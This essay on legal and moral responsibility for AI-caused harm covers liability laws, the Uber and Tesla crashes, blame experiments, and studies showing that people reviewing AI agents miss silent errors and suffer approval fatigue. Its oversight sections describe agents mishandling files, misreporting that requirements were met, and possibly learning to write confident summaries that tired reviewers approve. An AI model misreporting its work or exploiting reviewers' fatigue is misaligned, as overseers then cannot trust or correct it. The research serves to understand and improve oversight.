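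Suppose an AI heating controller overheats a boiler and starts a fire. The homeowner has to prove that the controller was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

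This directly counters the programmer's excuse in Matthias's rover example that the machine learned its bad habit later. It determines who bears the loss, which may be what the homeowner cares about most, but it doesn't show that the programmer deserves blame.

Most homeowners would struggle to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive eases their burden of proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. It can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

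The manufacturer also has a defence that could matter a great deal for AI. It escapes liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own engineers' ignorance is not enough, but the defence might apply if nobody could have known about the defect, which is the situation that worried Matthias. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances, so liability may differ between countries.

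The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company whose own agent sends money to the wrong supplier has to rely on its contract. The directive applies to deployers mainly when they substantially modify the product and so become manufacturers themselves. The Commission had proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over careless uses of AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

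### Forbidding the excuse that the AI acted alone

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not plead that the AI caused it autonomously. The defendant therefore cannot use the AI's autonomy to argue that no person or company caused the harm.

AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the machine, but it does not identify a human at fault. The law is short and covers the whole chain, from the company that trained a model to the shop that installed it. Its effect is limited because defendants can still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and point to the fault of other people or companies. In a negligence case, the injured person still has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If the developer tested well and the deployer supervised sensibly, both may still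 win.

A small claims case in Canada shows how a tribunal can reach the same result without a special law. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but it linked to a page on the site that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction afterwards, and was refused.

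In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

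The decision does not bind other courts, the amount was trivial for an airline, and Moffatt had unusually good evidence, a screenshot of the conversation. The case still illustrates how responsibility tends to fall on the business that uses an automated system to deal with its customers. Whoever built the chatbot played no part in the outcome, and Air Canada would have had to recover the money from any supplier itself.

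### Taking the driver out of the driver's seat

Prosecutors in road traffic cases have long had an obvious person to charge, the driver. In the Uber and Tesla crash cases, they charged the person behind the wheel even though software was steering. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to shift responsibility away from that person in advance, before a crash happens.

Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it or the road, ready to intervene. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for ensuring that it continues to meet this test. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to do the job. Vehicles that carry no one able to take over, such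 as driverless taxis, also need a licensed operator, which is also a company.

While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is not criminally responsible for how the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the authorities can order the company to fix the fault, compensate people or pay a penalty. A company that withholds safety information or gives the authorities false information can commit a crime, and so can a senior manager. A 2018 law requires the insurer to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was liable.

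The user-in-charge remains responsible for things such as insurance and being fit to drive. If the car asks them to take over, they have a set period to do so, after which they generally lose their immunity. The protection this immunity gives therefore depends heavily on how good the warning is and how much time it allows. The Act requires the authorisation rules to cover both, as well as what the car does if the person fails to respond.

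Of all these laws, this one assigns responsibility most clearly, because the government decides which vehicles qualify and checks the company before anyone switches the feature on. Cars that merely assist their drivers do not go through this process, and their drivers remain liable even when the software does most of the driving. The regime is not yet fully in place. In 2025 the government said it aimed to complete it in the second half of 2027.

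No comparable licence exists for AI agents. A government could in principle require one for a system that moves money or cuts off benefits, but "handles customers' affairs as well as a careful human" is a much harder standard to describe than "drives as safely as a careful human".

### Commanders and autonomous weapons

In war, the commander is usually considered responsible. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies this to weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding,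 although the department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not require a human in the loop for each shot. Human judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides where to use a weapon, for how long and against what. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory oversight.

The directive only partly answers Sparrow's worry about punishing an officer for a choice the weapon made. International criminal law holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A weapon is not a subordinate in this sense, because it cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander was personally guilty, for instance by launching the weapon knowing it would hit civilians. If the commander took proper care and the weapon malfunctioned, there may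 be no crime. The directive is also internal policy, so the families of the dead cannot sue under it, and a later administration can rewrite it.

International rules might eventually go further. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments did not decide whether it will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The decision does not yet assign responsibility to anyone.

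### What happens to the refused kettle?

The laws differ in whom they reach and in whether anyone has to have done something wrong.

| Technique | Who carries the burden | Must someone be at fault? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight duties (EU AI Act) | The developer for design, the deployer for staffing | A breached duty is enough, even without harm | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
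| Right to a human decision (GDPR, Article 22) | The organisation that makes the automated decision, which can be a scoring company | No; the prohibited decision is enough | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| Liability without fault (EU Product Liability Directive) | The manufacturer, including a software developer | No, but the product must be defective | Covers products released after 9 December 2026 |
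| No defence that the AI acted alone (California's AB 316) | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI | Depends on the claim; in negligence, yes | In force |
| Transfer to an approved company (UK Automated Vehicles Act) | The authorised or licensed company | The company answers for how the vehicle drives | Passed, but not fully in place |
| Command responsibility (US Directive 3000.09) | Commanders, operators and reviewing officials | For a criminal conviction, yes | US policy; international drafting about to begin |

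Return to the customer whose refund claim failed because she mentioned descaling her kettle. The last two rows are irrelevant to her, so suppose that she tries the others in turn. (She would have to live in more than one place to do this, but the exercise shows where each law stops.)

The AI Act's oversight duties won't help the customer even after December 2027, because retail refunds are not on the list of high-risk uses. The retailer can therefore leave its supervisor untrained without breaching Article 26. Other parts of the Act do apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that these have included transparency rules since August 2026. The customer should therefore be able to find out that she was dealing with an AI system, but knowing this won't get her the $40.

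It is less clear whether Article 22 applies. No person looked at her claim, so the decision was solely automated, but being refused $40 probably isn't a significant effect for most people. She could argue that refusing money she is legally owed has a legal effect. The retailer would reply that she still has a right to the money because she can sue for it. If she won that argument, the retailer would need one of the three exceptions, and under the contract exception it would have to let a person reconsider the decision. A supervisor who read her message would probably see that descaling a kettle is ordinary maintenance.

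If the same agent cut someone's housing benefit, there would be little argument that the effect was significant. The agency would need a law that authorises the automated decision and provides safeguards, including human intervention. The AI Act's oversight duties would eventually apply too.

The Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses such as a refused refund, so the kettle customer cannot use it to claim compensation for the agent's mistake. If the kettle had caught fire and burned her, she could have claimed against its manufacturer, but that claim would have had nothing to do with AI.

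That leaves the ordinary law on faulty goods, under which the retailer owes her the money whether or not anyone was careless. AB 316's bar on blaming the AI makes little difference here, because the refund agent's autonomy was never a good defence to a debt. It would matter more if her claim required proof of negligence. *Moffatt* is the nearest match to her case, and it suggests that a tribunal would not readily accept a retailer's argument that its software was to blame.

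The customer has a strong claim, but it is for a $40 kettle. Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 and had to wait until February 2024 for a decision. Most people would abandon a claim over a kettle much sooner. If the agent refuses 50 valid claims a day and only one customer in a hundred goes to a tribunal, the retailer will face a case every two days and keep nearly all the money it owes. A large fine from a regulator such as the CMA would change that calculation, but the regulator first has to notice the pattern of refusals.

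The law treats overpayments differently. If the agent pays out $4,000 instead of $40, the retailer bears the loss, and none of these laws was written with retailers in mind. The retailer can ask the customer to return the money. Whether it can recover anything from the developer depends on their contract, and a developer with a good lawyer will have limited its liability there. The supervisor has no contract with the developer and may never have seen the one her employer signed. None of these laws makes her pay for the mistake, but they don't stop her manager from blaming her for missing it.

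## Why does blame so often fall on the operator?

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $4,000 instead of $40, and the retailer's managers want to know how it happened. The log shows that the payment appeared on the supervisor's screen and that she didn't stop it. Earlier, the developer had not tested for extra zeros, a manager had set no upper limit on refunds, and somebody had decided that one person could watch 10,000 decisions a day. But the supervisor's failure to click "stop" is the easiest cause to find, because the log records it with her name and the time.

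In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes operators who have limited control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. She calls this position a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology, which still looks sound because the failure seems to be the human's fault.

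### The last person to touch the controls

Elish's clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The crash came 4 minutes and 20 seconds after ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The blockage made the autopilot disconnect and left the pilots without the usual protection against stalling. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so when a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

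French investigators listed several causes for the crash of Air France Flight 447, including training and the way the aircraft presented information, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the airspeed sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage people to blame the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if the handover is confusing. That leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Pilots have kept this responsibility even though control has spread to designers and software engineers over the decades.

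In the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

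Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and press reports and lawsuits focused on the computer and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to software. The technicians' screens had also indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when they were visibly at the controls and the news breaks before the investigation is over.

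Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so we can't use them to estimate how common moral crumple zones are. The pilots and the plant operators also made real mistakes, but Elish objects that people looked no further than those mistakes.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

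| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
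| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages, at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Every time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never identified that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's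 movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it.

The NTSB also found many failings at Uber. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. The self-driving unit had no safety division or corporate safety plan. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Nobody had ever reprimanded her, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB noted that people are consistently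 very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse at it as the automation gets better.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. The board's job is to prevent accidents, and it leaves legal blame to prosecutors. In March 2019 a county attorney announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

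Vasquez was partly to blame. She had a brake pedal and a clear view, and she could have put the phone away. But the people who removed the second operator and accepted the one-second delay had months to consider those decisions, and none of them faced charges. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car, and installed a camera that sounds an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

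### A jury divides the blame

A similar crash in Florida ended differently. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

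In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who admitted that he was distracted. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla was ordered to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

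McGee behaved much as Vasquez did, but a civil jury can assign a percentage of the fault to the driver and another to the company. A prosecutor can't divide a homicide charge that way, and has to prove that the company itself committed a crime. Criminal cases therefore tend to single out the person at the wheel, even when everyone agrees that others contributed.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cap would be about $128 million, counting only Tesla's share of the compensation.

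The same day, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* that there was no legal basis for punishing Tesla because the jury had held the driver primarily responsible. Here the driver's blame would shield the manufacturer, much as Elish describes. The argument seems weak, since punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, and whether Tesla oversold Autopilot doesn't depend on how badly McGee drove. The award could still be too large for other reasons.

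### How people apportion blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether people favour the machine. In an early set of studies, published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues described a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control, one of whom can correct the other. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as happened in Tempe, they blamed the machine less.

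Later experiments suggest two reasons. One is that people focus on who performed the final act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes scenarios in which either a human or an AI system tells the other to make money, and the other independently chooses to hack bank accounts. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. This would help explain why the person who clicks "approve" gets more blame than the person who designed the screen.

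The other reason is that people see an AI system as having less freedom than a person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants. They described a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants, without saying which member was at fault. One member was a person, and the other was either a second person or an AI. Participants rated the first person between 7 and 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI. This happened even when they imagined being that person. In the first study, they rated their own responsibility at 48 beside an AI and 41 beside a human colleague.

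It makes sense not to blame the AI, which can't deserve it, but the human in the story had done nothing to deserve the extra blame. The researchers did not preregister the four studies (publish their analysis plan in advance), although the result held in all of them.

People don't always punish someone more harshly when they consider them more responsible. In the experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants could spend points to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. They considered those who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but punished both groups equally.

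Blame taken from an AI can also fall on the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among a victim, the company deploying an AI system, the person using it, and the system itself. In one scenario, a scammer clones a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to fake her kidnapping, and her husband pays without checking. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI part of the blame. All the jurors were then told that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. A law like California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI, therefore doesn't guarantee that the deployer will pay.

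How responsible overseers feel depends on how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI left some participants all six options and restricted others to four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with a single option had made the best decisions up to then, because the AI always left the right option available, but they felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else.

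People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. This helps designers who want to remove dangerous choices, but an employer could abuse it by adding a second, useless button, which might make an operator feel responsible without giving her any more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

All of this evidence comes from people judging short stories or simulations, and the results are mixed. In a study by Matija Franklin and colleagues, participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones. The experiments suggest that people tend to blame the nearest human when fault is shared or unclear, but not that they favour machines in general.

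### When nobody can be blamed

An organisation can also arrange things so that no one takes the blame. The economist Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), calls this an **accountability sink**. A decision is handed to a rulebook or procedure that the people carrying it out can't change. An airline passenger who loses her seat can shout at the gate employee, who didn't write the policy and can't make an exception. Her complaint never reaches the people who wrote the policy. Davies's general rule is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

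Automated systems can easily become accountability sinks, in which no one answers for a decision. A customer phones about a refused refund and is told that "the system" decided. The supervisor can't override it, the supervisor's manager says the developer sets the thresholds, and the developer says the retailer chose the policy. German lenders and the credit agency SCHUFA had a similar arrangement until the EU's top court intervened.

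Procedures that allow no exceptions can serve a good purpose. A benefits clerk who can't make an exception can't be bribed or threatened into making one. These procedures do harm when complaints don't reach anyone who can change the rule, because the organisation then stops learning from its mistakes.

The same retailer can have both an accountability sink and a moral crumple zone. It can treat thousands of small refusals as nobody's decision when customers complain, yet blame the supervisor for missing one $4,000 payment that embarrasses the finance director. In both cases, the people who chose the thresholds and the staffing avoid having to explain their choices.

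### When is it fair to blame the operator?

Operators sometimes deserve blame, even when their employer was also at fault. Otherwise, many people who text while driving would be excused. The operator may be the only person present who can prevent a death, so everyone else has an interest in her trying hard, and the prospect of blame gives her a reason to stay off her phone.

The threat of punishment works only on things an operator can control. Vasquez could decide not to watch television, but nobody can stay alert through hours in which nothing happens just by deciding to. Blaming only the operator also gives the employer less reason to fix problems that the operator can't, such as the Volvo's automatic braking being switched off.

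It seems fair to blame an operator for failing to stop a harm if she had the knowledge, time, authority and means to intervene. The refund supervisor shows what each of these requires:

- **Knowledge:** her screen has to show that the receipt was for $40, and she needs to know that the agent sometimes adds zeros.
- **Time:** if she has to check 10,000 refunds in an eight-hour shift, she has less than three seconds for each.
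- **Authority:** a stop button isn't enough if her manager reprimands her whenever she uses it.
- **Means:** the button has to work before the money leaves, and she needs a real alternative to approving the payment.

An operator deserves blame for approving a $4,000 refund without looking if the software holds every refund above $500 until she has compared it with the receipt, but not if the refund goes by among thousands of other payments.

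An operator can also lack one of these conditions through her own fault. When Vasquez looked up, she had about a second left, too little to avoid the crash, but only because she had been looking away. Likewise, a manager who gives one supervisor 10,000 refunds a day leaves her too little time to check them, so the manager should answer for the mistakes the supervisor misses.

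## Can a human in the loop stop a wrong action?

Even if the retailer gives its refund supervisor the knowledge, time, authority and means to stop a wrong refund, she will stop it only if she notices that something is odd, understands what is wrong, decides to intervene, and acts before the money leaves.

Someone can be fairly good at every step and still miss most mistakes. If the supervisor had an independent 80% chance of success at each of the four steps, she would stop about 41% of the wrong refunds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

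### How many reviewers would it take?

Reading a customer's message, opening the receipt and comparing both with the returns policy might take two minutes. Checking all 10,000 of the agent's daily decisions would then take about 333 hours, which would require 42 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. One person working the same shift would have 2.9 seconds for each case.

Few retailers would hire 42 reviewers, because at $20 an hour they would cost about $6,700 a day, while the agent's 50 daily mistakes cost only $2,000 in total. A benefits agency has a stronger reason to pay for reviewers, because a wrong decision there can make somebody lose their home, but it needs just as many of them.

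Suppose the retailer hires one reviewer and asks her to check a sample. At two minutes per case, she can check 240 cases a day, or 2.4% of the total. If she picks them at random, she will see only about one of the day's 50 wrong decisions, however carefully she works.

She could also do harm. If she checked all the agent's decisions and wrongly reversed 1% of the correct ones, she would add about 100 mistakes a day, twice as many as she could prevent.

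*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. It compares sending a person five of an AI agent's actions a day to review with sending 500. Each extra request tires the reviewer a little, so beyond some point, sending more requests lets more harmful actions through. The paper models this fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so it doesn't establish where that point lies in practice.

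### What policies expect of the reviewer

Many governments nevertheless rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
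- Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact.
- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input. They generally want reviewers to be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other relevant information.

Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies requires. The first kind is the easiest to get around, because an agency can add a person who approves everything and say that the decision is no longer solely automated. (The SCHUFA ruling, a year later, made this harder in the EU.) The other two kinds depend on the person judging the algorithm's output well, which automation bias makes harder.

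**Automation bias**, or relying too much on a machine's output, causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a supervisor lets a $4,000 refund pass. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it, as when a supervisor confirms the refusal of a customer's claim for a kettle because the screen shows "misuse", even though the customer's message describes ordinary maintenance.

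The EU's AI Act asks that human overseers be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Explanations of the output don't reliably help either, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Reviewers who disagree with an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. American judges often overrule algorithms that assess defendants' risk, but frequently to detain people whom the algorithm would release. Judges in several studies also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

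A judge who departs from a risk score may be weighing something the score leaves out, though that would not easily explain the racial difference. Green also mentions an exception, a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their particular form of human review works before they adopt an algorithm, partly because he thinks ineffective review makes flawed systems look legitimate.

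### Noticing a mistake that looks fine

Most of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that produce a score or a prediction. An AI agent can take dozens of steps and hand over finished work, which gives the reviewer more to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on how well people check such work.

Researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

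Participants readily identified the visible defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They hadn't simply stopped checking. In one task the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers followed all 71 cases through these stages:

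| Stage | Cases remaining, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They most often failed to fix defects because they checked the wrong things. In five cases, though, they had the evidence in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

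Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of the successful sessions not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measures reviewers by clicks per hour could therefore penalize the ones who catch mistakes.

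Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. But if the effect is real, the refund supervisor's extra care would probably fade before the next mistake, since an average of 199 correct decisions come between mistakes.

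The 39% is not a general catch rate, because these were short laboratory exercises and success on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Real reviewers may do better when more is at stake, and one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But the participants had more reason to be suspicious than an office worker checking an agent that is nearly always right, since a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and the participants knew researchers were recording them.

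### Understanding what the agent did

A supervisor who notices something odd also needs to be able to tell whether it is wrong. This requires what automation researchers call **situation awareness**, a person's grasp of what a system is doing and what that means. People tend to lose it when they switch from doing a task to watching a machine do it.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related **irony of automation**. Automating the routine work leaves people with the rare, difficult cases and takes away the practice that would prepare them. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to take over just when the aircraft became hardest to fly. A clerk who has handled thousands of kettle returns knows that people descale kettles, but a supervisor who has only watched the agent may not.

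Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on reviewers' approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Requests for approval are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, an agent may ask permission to run a setup script without showing what the script will do to the user's files, so a user who approves the request also authorises effects they haven't been shown.

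Giving reviewers more information can also backfire. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web and shows its user a record of each step. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks, such as working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that question ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

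The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each format came with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

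The researchers then built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, and tested it against the original:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The study had too few participants for the difference in accuracy to mean much. People worked faster but became more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this confidence. The marks relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still received a check mark.

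A refund screen could have the same flaw. A tick beside "receipt checked" is worthless if the agent misread the receipt. It would be better to show the supervisor the receipt next to the proposed payment, so that she can see the receipt is for $40 and the payment is for $4,000.

### Deciding to say no

A reviewer who could recognise a bad action may still miss it because they have stopped checking carefully. **Approval fatigue** is this decline in attention after many requests for permission. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic responded by building a classifier that can approve or block actions in the user's place.

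Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar approval prompts, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Other users turn the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports about mishandled files, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, sometimes called "YOLO mode".

But the 93% figure doesn't show that anyone is being careless. Perhaps nearly everything that Claude Code asks to do is fine. Consider three supervisors, each of whom reviews 10,000 refunds that include 50 mistakes:

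- The first checks perfectly. She approves 99.5% and stops all 50 mistakes.
- The second approves everything and stops none.
- The third refuses 7% at random. She approves 93% and stops three or four of the mistakes, along with nearly 700 refunds that were correct.

The best and worst supervisors approve refunds at almost the same rate, and the supervisor with the lowest approval rate is nearly useless. Somebody has to know which refunds were wrong to tell the good supervisors from the bad ones.

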